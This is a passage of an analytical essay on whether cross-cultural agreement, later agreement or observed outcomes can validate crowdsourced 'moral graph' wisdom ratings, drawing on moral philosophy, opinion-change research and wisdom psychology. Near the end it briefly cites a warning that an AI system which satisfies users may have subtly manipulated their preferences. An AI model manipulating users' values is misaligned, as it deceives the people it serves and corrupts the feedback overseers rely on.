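In 1888, Francis Galton raised a problem that affects all comparisons between societies. The anthropologist Edward Tylor had presented patterns in the marriage customs of several hundred peoples. Galton asked how many of the cases were independent, since some societies might have copied a custom from their neighbours or inherited it from common ancestors. Ten villages that learned a rule from the same missionary provide little more evidence for the rule than one village does.

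Statisticians can estimate how much evidence is lost. If *n* societies' answers have an average correlation of *ρ* with one another because of shared history, they are worth about as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent societies. With 60 societies and a correlation of only 0.1, this is 60/6.9, or about nine. Adding more societies hardly helps, because even 600 would be worth fewer than ten.

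Curry and colleagues used an existing sample designed to reduce this problem, with societies from six regions of the world. That makes recent borrowing less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the sources date from 1704 to 2009, when missionaries, traders and colonial officials were spreading their own rules. Also, anthropologists wrote many of the reports, and if they had similar training, they may have noticed and praised similar things.

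Online studies have a modern version of the same problem. Awad and colleagues estimate that about a third of the participants in their trolley study were young, college-educated men. A student in São Paulo and another in Seoul may have watched the same films and read the same websites, so their agreement is weaker evidence about Brazil and South Korea than it seems. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that members of a horticultural population in Nicaragua, who are further from this shared culture, also widely accepted sacrificing one person to save more. Language seems to have been less of a problem for the 2018 Moral Machine study, because the same clusters appeared among participants who relied only on the pictures.

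A moral graph can't use pictures, and if one language model wrote the stories for every country, it could sway raters everywhere in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models and found that nearly all their English answers favoured secular values and self-expression. Their answers in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way, though less strongly, while some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi. Stories written by a model could therefore make countries seem to agree when they don't, or create a disagreement between English and Hindi speakers that comes from the model. Having local people write the stories would reduce both risks.

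### Whether evolution explains the agreement

Societies that never had any contact could still agree because their members belong to the same species. Biologists have a simple rule for when natural selection favours helping a relative. A gene for helping tends to spread if

*r* × *b* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the relative, and *r* is how closely they are related (one half for full siblings). Both are measured in offspring, so helping a brother pays off in this sense if he gains more than twice what the helper loses. Nothing in the formula depends on whether helping him is morally right. If selection produced a disposition to approve of helping family, people in all 60 societies would approve of it whether or not they were correct.

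The philosopher Sharon Street made this into a general argument against moral realism in 2006. She argued that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value, and that realists have to explain how this influence relates to moral truth. If there is no relation, evolution could have pushed people towards the truth only by a remarkable coincidence. If realists reply that our ancestors survived because they could detect moral truths, their scientific explanation is worse than the simpler one that people who cared for their children left more descendants.

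In a realist reply from 2010, David Enoch assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favours attitudes that help creatures survive, so it would tend to produce attitudes that favour something good, even though it doesn't detect goodness. The match between people's values and the truth would then not be a coincidence. Critics object that Enoch defends the reliability of moral judgments by relying on one, that survival is good. Realists answer that nobody can assess the reliability of any kind of thinking without using some of that same thinking.

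Other realists point out that people can reason beyond what evolution gave them. Natural selection may explain why humans can count, but it hardly explains why mathematicians agree about calculus. On this view, agreement is better evidence when it goes against an evolved tendency. If people in many cultures came to think that strangers' children matter as much as their own, moral reasoning would explain the agreement better than natural selection would.

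The objection therefore affects some arrows more than others. It is strong against an arrow towards loyalty to one's family, since people would probably draw that arrow whether or not it was right. It is weaker against the arrow from discipline to curiosity, because it is hard to see how selection would have settled a question about homework, although it may have shaped parents' deeper concern for their children's success. Street also directs her argument at truths that don't depend on what people value. She thinks that what is valuable for people depends on their own attitudes, and on that view a universal human attitude helps make something valuable. Agreement would then be evidence about which values follow from what people everywhere care about, though people could still share a mistake about what follows.

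### What disagreement shows

If agreement is evidence for an arrow, disagreement might seem like evidence against it. John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued in 2008 that some moral disagreements would persist even among people who were informed, impartial and reasoning well, and that this is a problem for realism. One of their examples comes from research by Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on attitudes to honour in the United States. The researchers sent employers letters from an invented job applicant with a criminal record. In one version, he had killed a man who boasted in a bar about sleeping with his fiancée. Employers in the South and West responded more sympathetically to this letter than those in the North. When the applicant had stolen cars instead, responses didn't differ by region.

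One reply is that northerners and southerners may have had the same concern, protecting their families, but lived in circumstances where different behaviour served it. Nisbett and Cohen traced the southern attitude to herding communities, where thieves could easily take a family's animals, the law offered little protection, and a man known for violent revenge was safer. But few of the employers who received the letters would have been herders, and they all had the same account of the fight. Doris and Plakias therefore thought the remaining difference was plausibly about values.

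In another case, officials frame an innocent man to prevent deadly riots. Chinese participants were less likely than Americans to call this wrong, and more likely to hold the potential rioters responsible. Both groups read the same story, but they may have filled in missing details differently, for instance by assuming that the riots would be worse or that the deception would stay secret. Studies that use short stories can rarely rule this out.

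The Moral Machine offers a clearer example of circumstances shaping moral judgments. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more willing to save pedestrians who crossed illegally. Awad and colleagues suggest that people in these countries are used to seeing rules broken without punishment. Crossing against a signal is hardly reckless where everyone does it, and a northern European who had lived there for a year might judge the pedestrian just as leniently.

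People can also agree about which considerations matter but disagree about how much. Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, asked people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and Brazil which arguments supported each side of various moral questions. The four populations largely agreed, as did liberals and conservatives in the United States. For example, someone who opposes assisted dying can see that concern for liberty is a reason to allow it. So before treating a disagreement about homework as a conflict of values, researchers could check whether raters in both countries recognize the same reasons for discipline and for curiosity.

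The meaning of a remaining disagreement depends on a philosophical question that no survey can answer. *The Relativistic Car* describes two cultures with opposite views of an action. Relativists say the action is right for members of one culture and wrong for members of the other, while universalists say one of the cultures must be mistaken. If relativists are correct, American raters could be right about American parents even if every other country disagreed, and foreign support wouldn't make them more likely to be right. Using agreement across cultures to validate ratings therefore assumes that the cultures are answering the same question. Even universalists can't tell from a disagreement alone which culture is wrong. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* argues that crowdsourcing can't adequately justify an AI system's answer to a moral question on which people reasonably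 disagree.

Some disagreements may arise because raters understand the context attached to an arrow differently. "When motivation is an issue" could mean something very different where a single exam decides whether a child goes to university. Researchers could describe two families in detail, one facing such an exam and the other in a school system that offers second chances, and ask raters in both countries about both families. If everyone favoured discipline for the first family and curiosity for the second, the apparent cultural disagreement would have come from differences between the school systems. If raters in the two countries still disagreed about the same family, the graph would need a separate arrow for each country, or no arrow at all.

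## Agreement of later raters

Raters from different cultures might agree only because the same fashion has reached all their countries. Most fashions pass, so researchers could check for this by collecting new ratings later. David Hume thought lasting admiration was a sign of good art. Similarly, a preference for curiosity that lasted for decades would be harder to dismiss as a fashion than one that lasted a few years.

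The most informative case is a minority judgment that later becomes common, as the condemnation of slavery did, because popularity can't explain why its early supporters held it. Klingefjord and colleagues say they want the "forward edge" of wisdom, so a natural test of their graph is whether values that raters called wiser when few people held them later win wider support. But fashions also start with a few early followers, so it matters why a value spread.

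### Three ways to ask again

Researchers can ask the same people a question again, ask new people later, or compare people from different generations.

Researchers can see individuals change their minds only by asking the same people again. If 30% of a group of parents prefer curiosity now and 55% of them do in five years, researchers can find the parents who switched and ask what changed. But answers also change for no good reason. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, asked Americans about nine moral issues twice, about a week apart, on a scale from −100 to 100. On a single issue, people's changes had a standard deviation of about 48 points, though some of this may be because many of them had just read a short argument. For each person's average over the nine issues, the standard deviation of the changes was 18. If the nine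 changes had been unrelated, it would have been 48/√9, or 16, so most of the movement was specific to single answers, and much of it was probably noise. Dropout is also a problem, as only 466 of the 795 people who took the first survey finished the second.

New raters have no earlier answer to stay consistent with. Their votes can show that a population's views have changed, but not whose views changed or why. Researchers must also allow for chance when choosing which minority views to follow up. Suppose people are evenly split on an arrow in the 2023 graph. With 15 raters, there is a 15% chance that five or fewer will support it. If researchers select such arrows and ask 15 new people about each, average support will rise to 7.5 votes even though nobody has changed their mind. They should therefore use one set of votes to select the minority views and another to measure their starting support.

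Comparing generations can show that a view is spreading even if nobody has reconsidered it. If 30% of older people and 60% of younger people prefer curiosity, and the two groups are the same size, 45% prefer it overall. That share will reach 60% once a new generation with the same views as the younger one has replaced the older one. The young may have learned from their parents' mistakes, or they may just have grown up with a different fashion. Some may return to discipline when their own children face exams. Following people born in the same decade through several surveys would help to separate these explanations. Jansson and Strimling say that American opinion on moral issues has changed too fast for generational differences to explain it, and that many people must therefore have changed their minds.

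### Which moral opinions spread

Many moral opinions have gained ground in American polls. In *The connection between moral positions and moral arguments drives opinion change* (2019), Pontus Strimling and three other researchers in Sweden tried to explain which ones do. The paper covered 74 moral issues in polls from 1972 to 2016.

The team borrows from psychologists who sort moral arguments into a few kinds. Arguments about harm and fairness matter to both liberals and conservatives, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity matter mainly to conservatives. The team's theory is that an opinion will spread if arguments about harm and fairness support it better than they support the opposite opinion.

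To measure this, the researchers asked people a yes-or-no moral question and showed them a list of general arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly". People ticked the arguments that justified their own answer, then those they thought the other side would use. For each argument about harm or fairness, the researchers subtracted the share of people who ticked it for "no" from the share who ticked it for "yes". The average difference is the *argument advantage* of "yes", which can range from −1 to 1. For example, if 60% tick a fairness argument for "yes" and 20% tick it for "no", the difference is 0.40. If 30% tick a harm argument for "yes" and 40% tick it for "no", the difference is −0.10. The argument advantage across the two is 0.15.

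According to Jansson and Strimling, this measure explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinions changed, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity explained little. The theory also explains why, as Nautilus reported, support for gay rights grew faster than support for abortion rights, where considerations of harm and fairness are less clear-cut.

The timing weakens this result. The opinions had been changing since 1972, but the researchers asked about the arguments only recently, and people may connect gay rights with fairness partly because that side has been winning. The measure hardly depends on a respondent's age or education, or even on whether they agree with the opinion. This counts against that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because nobody collected the measure in 1972.

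Forecasts avoid part of this problem. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) published forecasts for 102 opinions before the next results of the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. The 2020–21 survey covered 60 of them. The forecasts were right about the direction of change for 68% of these, compared with 60% for forecasts that extended past trends. The size of the change was harder to predict, with a typical error of 5.4 percentage points, the same as for extending past trends and barely better than the 5.7 for assuming no change.

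The survey had switched from interviews to an online questionnaire, and its response rate had fallen from 60% to 17%, so some of the apparent changes may reflect a change in who answered. Strimling and colleagues left out 14 opinions connected with events such as the murder of George Floyd, an exclusion they had not planned, and the forecasts had the right direction for 76% of the rest.

### How an argument's audience changes opinion

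The theory also has a mathematical version, which Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, set out for a population of liberals and conservatives. Let *l* and *c* be the shares of each group that hold the opinion with the argument advantage, and *p* its share in the whole population. In each period, a person has a chance *d* of hearing someone argue for their own opinion, and a chance *s* of changing their mind if they disagree and the argument is one they accept. The size of the advantage is *a*, between 0 and 1. Then

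change in *l* = *ds* × [ (1 − *l*)*p* − (1 − *a*)*l*(1 − *p*) ]

change in *c* = *ds* × [ (1 − *c*)*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) ] = *ds* × (*p* − *c*)

In each pair of square brackets, the first term stands for people who switch to the advantaged opinion and the second for people who abandon it. The factor (1 − *a*) makes liberals less likely to abandon it, because the arguments against it appeal to them less.

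Suppose both groups start evenly divided, *a* is 0.5 and *ds* is 0.1. In the first period, 2.5% of liberals switch to the advantaged opinion and 1.25% leave it, so its share among them rises to 51.25%. Conservatives switch equally often in both directions, so its share among them stays at 50%. But now conservatives meet slightly more people who argue for the advantaged opinion, so they start to shift toward it too.

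If discussion drives the change, people who discuss politics more should have moved further. *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) found this pattern among liberals in two American surveys, with 4,395 and 17,653 respondents. Liberals who talked about politics more often were more likely to hold liberal opinions, especially opinions with a large argument advantage. Among conservatives, the frequency of discussion made little difference, as the model predicts if they accept arguments from both sides. But liberals who often talk about politics may just know better which opinions their side holds. That could produce much the same pattern, since opinions with an argument advantage are usually the liberal ones.

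Jansson and Strimling's experiment tested persuasion directly. After the first survey, they randomly divided people into three groups. One group answered again. The other two first read an argument for each of nine positions, which ranged from legalizing same-sex marriage to banning pornography. One read arguments about harm and fairness, such as that banning same-sex marriage is discrimination. The other read arguments about loyalty, authority or purity, such as that stable marriages make a stable society. The analysis included 375 people. The table shows the average change towards the positions among liberals and conservatives, on the 200-point scale.

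| | No argument | Harm and fairness | Loyalty, authority or purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | −3.3 | +5.6 | −5.5 |
| Conservatives | −3.5 | +5.7 | +4.5 |

Arguments about harm and fairness moved both groups by about nine points compared with no argument. The other arguments moved only conservatives, since the liberals' −5.5 was not significantly different from −3.3. This supports the theory's central assumption, but the researchers measured opinions immediately after people read the arguments, so they don't know whether the effects lasted.

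### Better reasons or a wider audience

These findings fit two explanations of why a minority view becomes common. The first is that harm and fairness matter most in morality, so better reasons gradually win. The second is that arguments about harm and fairness appeal to more people. According to *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, nearly everyone seems to value such arguments, while many people hardly value arguments about loyalty, authority or purity. An opinion with arguments that appeal to everyone will tend to beat one with arguments that appeal to half the population, whichever opinion is right. Strimling says much the same about care and fairness in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*.

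The equations produce the change from the wider audience alone, with no variable for whether an opinion is correct, so the model's success isn't evidence that later majorities are wiser. It doesn't refute the first explanation either, since arguments about harm and fairness may have a wide audience because they are good reasons.

Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues tested the theory on 33 issues in 94 societies. Argument advantage correlated at 0.63 with the direction and speed of change. The correlation for arguments about loyalty, authority and purity was −0.65, so the results could also mean that people had simply lost interest in tradition.

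Some of the changes are also hard to see as gains in wisdom. Across 16 societies, the odds that people accepted keeping money they had found rose by about 40% per decade. Across 35 societies, the odds that they accepted parents beating their children rose by about 15% per decade, although arguments about harm and fairness count against it. Support for giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens fell despite a large argument advantage. Strimling and colleagues suggest that growing migration may have raised new concerns. Anyone who treats later agreement as a sign of wisdom has to explain why these trends shouldn't count.

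Jansson and Strimling compared different kinds of argument but did not vary the quality of arguments within one kind. An experiment that did so could help separate the two explanations. Some parents might read a claim that strict homework routines harm children, supported by sound studies, while others read the same claim with studies that don't show it. If both versions were equally persuasive even after people had time to check them, the appeal of harm as a topic would explain the effect. If the sound version won more lasting support, the quality of the reasons would matter too.

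### Whether centuries of convergence point to the truth

Better reasons may take longer to prevail than the few decades that polls cover. Huemer (2016) looks at centuries of change in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* and argues that people around the world are converging on liberal values because those values are correct. By liberal values he means treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity, and opposing needless violence and coercion. His evidence includes the abolition of slavery and judicial torture, votes for women, the spread of democracy, and the fall in Europe's murder rate from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about three today.

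He compares this history with the history of science. Ancient Egyptians and the Iroquois told different stories about how the world was made, while astronomers in Egypt and Japan now give the same age for the Earth. If people have even a modest ability to discover facts, he expects early disagreement followed by slow convergence, and he finds the same pattern in ethics. If moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is unjust, people were likely to recognize the injustice eventually and abolish slavery. He doesn't claim that injustice physically causes events.

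Huemer thinks a few people in each period are less biased than the rest and see slightly beyond their society's values. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but could not accept tolerating atheists. Reformers like him tend to argue well and hold influential positions. Once their view becomes normal, the next reformers can go further.

On Huemer's account, most people at any time are mistaken about some moral questions, and a small minority is closer to the truth. This is a problem for the moral graph, which draws its arrows from majority votes. Even if Huemer is right about the long run, later raters might agree with those who voted against an arrow.

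Wealth is one of several rival explanations that Huemer's argument also faces. Modernization theorists argue that people who grow up in prosperity and security care more about individual rights. Huemer answers one version of this idea by saying that aristocrats were rich and secure but rarely liberal. But aristocrats had an interest in keeping other people subordinate, so they don't show what happens when a whole society becomes prosperous and educated.

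Power can also spread norms. Governments may adopt the norms of powerful countries to gain approval or avoid punishment. Brazil, for instance, ended its Atlantic slave trade in 1850 under pressure from the British navy. Huemer argues that natural selection works too slowly to explain such rapid changes, and that it would be a strange coincidence if slavery, torture and the exclusion of women had all lost support for unrelated reasons. But these changes influenced one another, so, like Galton's neighbouring societies, they can't count as independent cases. Campaigners against slavery inspired campaigners for women's rights, and the end of colonial rule helped to spread democracy.

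Generational replacement also makes today's near-unanimity weaker evidence. Huemer accepts that most people now learn from their culture that slavery is wrong, and he argues that they can still know it if their culture reached this view reliably. The evidence then lies mainly in why earlier people changed their minds, and the millions who later grew up with the new view add little to it.

Finally, people who judge the past by present standards will see almost any history that led to the present as progress. If admirers of conquest had won, their historians might also have described a long moral improvement. Huemer answers that liberal values are coherent and go against people's bias towards their own group, which makes them look more like the result of reflection. The point about bias is more helpful, because researchers can look for self-interest without first deciding which values are correct.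 Coherence is less helpful, since a strict hierarchy can also be coherent.

Huemer's argument is therefore most persuasive when people gave up something that benefited them and did so without outside pressure. The preference for curiosity over discipline would have to pass the same test, so ten more years of growing popularity wouldn't be enough.

### Old texts as a substitute for past raters

Researchers can't survey people from past centuries, but they can study the writing that survives. For *ProgressGym* (2024), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues trained language models on texts from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, so that each model would reflect the values of its time. They wanted to help developers avoid AI systems that lock in present-day moral views. The project sets AI systems three tasks: following values as they change, predicting how they will change next, and handling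 the feedback that arises when people and AI systems influence each other's values.

In principle, a researcher could use such models as stand-ins for past raters. A model of the eighteenth century might rate two values, and a model of the nineteenth could show which one became more common. But in most early societies, only a small, privileged group could write. The team also started from Llama 3, which was already trained on modern text, so present-day values may have leaked into the historical models. And a system that correctly predicted a century of moral decline would score well on the prediction task.

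*The Lock-in Hypothesis*, a 2025 follow-up by Qiu and other colleagues, examines the feedback between people and chatbots. They worried that chatbots learn people's opinions and repeat them back, which makes those opinions harder to change. Using simulations and records of ChatGPT conversations, they reported sudden and lasting falls in diversity after new versions were released. The records can't prove that the new versions caused the falls. But if chatbots do reduce diversity, raters in 2036 may agree because they have been talking to the same few systems.

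### How earlier ratings can produce later agreement

People can also agree because they copy one another. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment, known as Music Lab, in which about 14,000 participants listened to 48 songs by unknown bands and could download the ones they liked. Some chose without seeing other people's choices. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

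All eight worlds had the same songs and started with no downloads, but different songs became hits. One song came first in one world and 40th in another. The songs that people liked best when choosing independently rarely did badly, and those they liked least rarely did well, but the others could end up almost anywhere.

The researchers in this experiment could see how much luck was involved because they ran eight worlds that had no contact with one another. The historical evidence allows no such comparison, because moral history has run only once, in societies that traded with, conquered and read about each other. A value that is now popular almost everywhere might have been a minor one if a few early events had gone differently.

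Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) found that a single vote can start this process. They studied more than 100,000 comments on a news website and randomly gave some of them an upvote or a downvote as soon as they appeared. A false upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by 25% on average. False downvotes had no lasting effect because other readers corrected them. The herding varied by topic and was clear for politics.

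Moral judgments might be more stable. Luttrell and Togans (2021) cite research showing that people resist group pressure more when they see an issue as a moral one. But *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) found that group opinion can still sway moral judgments. Its 2,159 participants each read two everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum, such as whether someone was wrong to hide from their partner that they were a millionaire. They said who was at fault and how confident they were. Some then saw what share of Reddit users agreed with them, some saw how certain each side was, and some saw both. A control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then answered again.

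In the control group, 5.3% of judgments weakened, meaning that the person changed their verdict or became less confident. The share rose to 15.9% among people who saw how many users agreed with them but saw no arguments. It was 27.3% for those who learned they were in the minority and 7.9% for those in the majority. Judgments also became stronger more often, especially among people who learned they were in the majority. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the revised judgments were better, and they measured only the immediate effect.

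Small effects of this kind can build up if raters see the results repeatedly. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer curiosity to discipline, and that each time they see the current result, 10% of the minority and 3% of the majority switch sides. The majority grows to 62% after one round and 64% after two, and settles at about 77%. If discipline had started with 60%, it would have settled at about 77% too. A researcher who saw only the first and last surveys might conclude that people had gradually recognized the wiser value.

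### Designing a later test

Later raters should therefore not see the earlier results. This is difficult to ensure once researchers have published a graph, and even harder if developers use it to train chatbots. The researchers could keep a random selection of arrows secret until the second round. If support grew only for the published arrows, publicity would be the likely cause. They could also show the old result to a random group of the new raters and measure how much it sways them.

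The main test should use raters who took no part in the first round. Researchers could question the original raters again as a separate group, to learn who changed their mind and what experiences or arguments persuaded them. Both groups should read the same stories as before, since new ones might change the votes by being more persuasive. Some raters should also see stories by other authors, in case everyone is still reacting to the way GPT-4 tells them.

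Researchers also need to record in advance which values they expect to spread, by when, and how they will measure the spread. Otherwise they can look back after ten years, pick out the values that spread, and credit the early raters with foresight. At the same time, they should record forecasts from simpler methods, such as extrapolating past trends.

Suppose raters call the less common value wiser in 40 pairs, and ten years later that value has become more common in 28 of them (70%). If each value had an independent, even chance of rising, 28 or more would rise less than 1% of the time. But forecasts from argument advantage got the direction right for 68% of opinions without asking anyone which was wiser. The ratings would have to do better than such forecasts on the same pairs. The most useful pairs would be those in which arguments about harm and fairness support both values equally. If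 the value rated wiser still spread more often in those pairs, the wider audience for such arguments couldn't explain it.

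## Whether ratings predict anything later observed

A wisdom rating could predict how other people will rate the same pair of values, whether people who adopt the higher-rated value will later be glad they did, and how their lives will go. For the homework pair, researchers could check whether a new sample also prefers curiosity and, a year after parents switch to it, whether they regret the change and whether their sons are doing any homework.

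Other people's ratings are the easiest outcome to predict, but predicting them correctly shows only that the ratings are reliable. If 72% of one sample call curiosity wiser, roughly 72% of the next sample probably will too, since the same kind of people are reading the same story. Forecasts of public opinion also predict only what people will say. Letting raters deliberate and then asking them again would test whether their judgments are stable, but not whether those judgments are right.

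The 2023 trial included a test of this kind. Participants saw six values that other people had expressed, some about the same scenario and some about a different one, and selected those they thought wise to apply. They chose values from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and values from other scenarios 38.3%. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalize to new situations. But the software drew the six from values that were new or already had many votes, and favoured those closest to the participant's own card. Under those conditions, participants would often choose a value with broad appeal in any scenario, whether or not it suited the situation.

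### What the 89% figure measured

It is unclear whether the trial's 89% result shows endorsement, because the paper describes it in two ways. According to the results section, each participant saw their own value beside two neighbours in the graph. Others had voted one neighbour wiser than the participant's value and the other less wise, and 89% of participants agreed that their value's position was fair. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues write that they asked people with a "less wise" value whether they endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, and that 89% did. The appendix cites the results section for this figure, so both descriptions apparently refer to the same answers.

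Accepting a ranking because most people voted for it is different from endorsing it. A candidate who loses an election can call the result fair and still think she was the better candidate. Likewise, a parent who ranked discipline above curiosity may accept the opposite ranking because most people voted for it, and still enforce homework at six o'clock. A parent who endorses the new ranking has given up the original one.

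The descriptions also cover different people. The results section reports on participants in general, including those whose values did well, while the appendix covers only those whose values lost. If half the participants held a value that wasn't outvoted, and all of them thought its position was fair, the overall figure would be 89% with only 78% agreement among the rest.

The abstract has a third version, in which 89% thought the final moral graph was fair. Edelman and colleagues later gave a fourth, in which 89% thought both the process and the output were fair. But each participant saw only three of the 85 values when asked about fairness, so they can't have been judging the whole graph.

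The wording matters because Klingefjord and colleagues rely on the stronger claim. They cite the result to support the assumption that wisdom judgments carry over from one pair to the next, which their use of PageRank requires. They also argue that because participants endorsed values others ranked above their own, people may be able to check the moral reasoning of an AI system more capable than they are. Agreement that one's own value is fairly placed supports neither conclusion.

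Even if 89% did endorse the winning value, they knew how others had voted, so some may have deferred to the majority. Majority opinion also swayed people in the experiment with Reddit dilemmas. The trial did not check whether any of those who endorsed the value had tried to live by it.

### What a forecast of endorsement would have to ask

The paper's definition of a wiser value suggests it would be better to ask parents who have switched from discipline to curiosity whether they still fall back on discipline when their son refuses to work, and whether they would make the same change again.

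Researchers can find out after a month who has really adopted the new value, but they should ask about regret much later, once something has tested the choice. A parent who is delighted with the choice in June may regret it the following spring, when their son fails an entrance exam.

Researchers also have to survey the people who gave up. Suppose 100 parents try following their child's curiosity, and 60 are still doing it a year later. Of those 60, 54 are glad they started, but only 8 of the 40 who stopped say the same. Surveying only the parents who kept going would give a satisfaction rate of 90%, while the rate among everyone who tried is 62%.

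People tend to defend whatever path they took, so even a 62% approval rate means little by itself. If 60% of parents who adopted discipline are also glad they did, the rating predicted almost nothing. If ratings are predictive, then across many pairs, values that won 90% of the votes should produce clearly more lasting endorsement than values that won 55%.

A chatbot that recommends a value can also cause the later endorsement that is supposed to confirm the recommendation. Edelman and colleagues warn that when people are satisfied with an AI system, it may have understood their preferences or subtly manipulated them, and there is no clear way to tell which. A parent who has spent a year hearing a chatbot praise curiosity may endorse it for that reason alone. Researchers should therefore ask the parent again some months after the parent has stopped using the chatbot.

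### Research on wise people

Psychologists have studied for three decades how wisdom relates to the way people's lives go, but they have measured the wisdom of people, not of values. Paul Baltes's group in Berlin developed the oldest performance test of wisdom. Participants think aloud about a hard problem, such as a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. Trained raters then score the answer on five criteria: knowledge of human life, knowledge of ways to handle its problems, attention to context, tolerance of other people's values, and recognition of uncertainty. Participants get a low score if they just say that the girl is too young, and a higher one if they also ask whether she is seriously ill, has lost her parents or lives where early marriage is customary.

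Igor Grossmann and his colleagues instead use conflicts from newspaper articles or letters to an advice column. Participants predict how a conflict will unfold and explain why. Raters look for signs that participants considered each side's perspective, expected change, saw several possible outcomes, admitted what they didn't know, and sought compromise or a resolution. In 2013 the team reported that Americans who reasoned more wisely in this sense were more satisfied with their lives, had better relationships and lived longer. Of these outcomes, only length of life has to be observed after the test.

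The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, which Justin Brienza and colleagues published in 2018, is a self-report measure. People recall a difficult conflict with a close friend, write down when it happened and what they thought and felt, and then answer 21 questions about how they reasoned at the time. Asking about a particular episode makes it harder for people to flatter themselves. Scores vary considerably between situations, so a single episode doesn't reliably show how wise someone generally is. According to *The Wise Mind Balances the Abstract and the Concrete* (2024), research by Grossmann, Brienza and others has linked wise reasoning with wellbeing and with helping others.

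*Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2023) provides the broadest summary. Its analysis of wellbeing combined 44 articles and unpublished projects. Performance tests and self-reports of wisdom both correlated with feeling happy and satisfied, and with a sense of growth and purpose. The link with personal growth was especially clear.

In this field, researchers typically regard a correlation of 0.10 as small, 0.20 as medium and 0.30 as large. The correlations in *Was Aristotle right about moral decision-making?* (2025), a study of practical wisdom with British and American samples, ranged from about zero to 0.30. The table shows some of the British results.

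| Component of practical wisdom | Emotional health | Character strengths | Meaning and purpose | Financial security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying virtues | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Seeing what is morally relevant in a situation | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Regulating emotions | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Negative moral emotion | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

With a correlation of 0.30, someone above average on one measure has about a 60% chance of being above average on the other, compared with 50% if the measures were unrelated. The highest correlations involved character strengths, which are close to what most people mean by wisdom.

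Few of these results concern later outcomes. All the studies that Dong and colleagues combined were cross-sectional, meaning that they measured wisdom and wellbeing at the same time. Researchers still often write that wisdom "predicts" wellbeing, meaning that one score helps to estimate the other. *Wisdom and Life Purpose as Predictors of Mental Well-Being* (2026) is also a cross-sectional study, as its full title states. A summary of the meta-analysis published by SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, concludes that wisdom "is its own path to happiness". The data fit that conclusion, but they fit equally well with the reverse explanation, that happiness makes it easier to consider the other side of a quarrel.

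Part of the correlation may also come from how researchers define wisdom. *Looking Beyond Linear* explains that the sociologist Monika Ardelt, who designed a widely used questionnaire, regards high wellbeing as a core characteristic of very wise people. If a questionnaire reflects that view, contented people will tend to score well on it. Dong and colleagues also describe a paradox in self-reports. Wise people may rate themselves modestly because they know their limitations, while foolish people may give themselves high marks because they don't notice theirs.

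### Why findings about people may not apply to values

One finding does support asking ordinary people about wisdom. In some studies, untrained raters give each answer to the Berlin tasks a single score based on their own idea of what is wise. Dong and colleagues report that these scores have moderate to large correlations with those of trained raters. Ordinary people can therefore recognize roughly what psychologists mean by wise reasoning without learning the criteria.

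But those raters judge how someone reasons, not which value that person ends up with. Two parents might each think carefully about their son's temperament, admit that they could be wrong and ask what he wants. One might then decide on a strict routine and the other might decide to follow his interests. Both could get high scores, and if both are happy, that is no evidence for either value.

Raters of a moral graph have to recognize which considerations matter in a situation. That skill seems closest to the first two components in the table, which had almost no correlation with any aspect of flourishing. The correlations came mainly from the emotional components, which a choice between two values cards doesn't measure.

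Another approach would be to find out which values wise people hold. *Wisdom and value orientations* compared six measures of wisdom with the Schwartz Value Survey, a standard questionnaire that lists being curious under "self-direction" and being self-disciplined under "conformity". Self-direction correlated positively with three of the six measures, but the other three had no significant correlation with any value, so any support for curiosity depends on which measure is used. Adults also answer the questionnaire about their own guiding principles, and an adult who values independence may still think that a ten-year-old needs a timetable.

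Results don't even transfer reliably from one wisdom measure to another. Dong and colleagues report that correlations between measures usually range from 0.20 to 0.40. *How to measure wisdom* (2013) attributes large conceptual differences to the theories behind them. If measure X correlates *r*₁ with measure Y, and Y correlates *r*₂ with wellbeing, the correlation between X and wellbeing must lie within

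*r*₁*r*₂ ± √[ (1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²) ]

If two wisdom tests correlate at 0.30, and one of them correlates with wellbeing at 0.30, the other's correlation with wellbeing could be anywhere from −0.82 to 1. So if one test correlates with wellbeing, we can infer almost nothing about whether another does. A vote on values differs from a test of people even more than these tests differ from each other.

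### Choosing an outcome is a value judgment

Suppose researchers do follow families over time and find that the children whose parents chose curiosity are better off. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls findings like this "mixed claims". They are empirical, but the definition of at least one variable depends on a value judgment. The researchers' choice of questionnaire may therefore decide the result, because counting enjoyment of learning as part of children's wellbeing favours curiosity, while counting persistence at dull tasks favours discipline.

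In a related point, Edelman and colleagues argue that separating people's true preferences from distorted ones requires judgments about human flourishing that can't be derived from the preferences themselves. Someone has to decide what counts as being fully informed, or which choices to ignore because of addiction.

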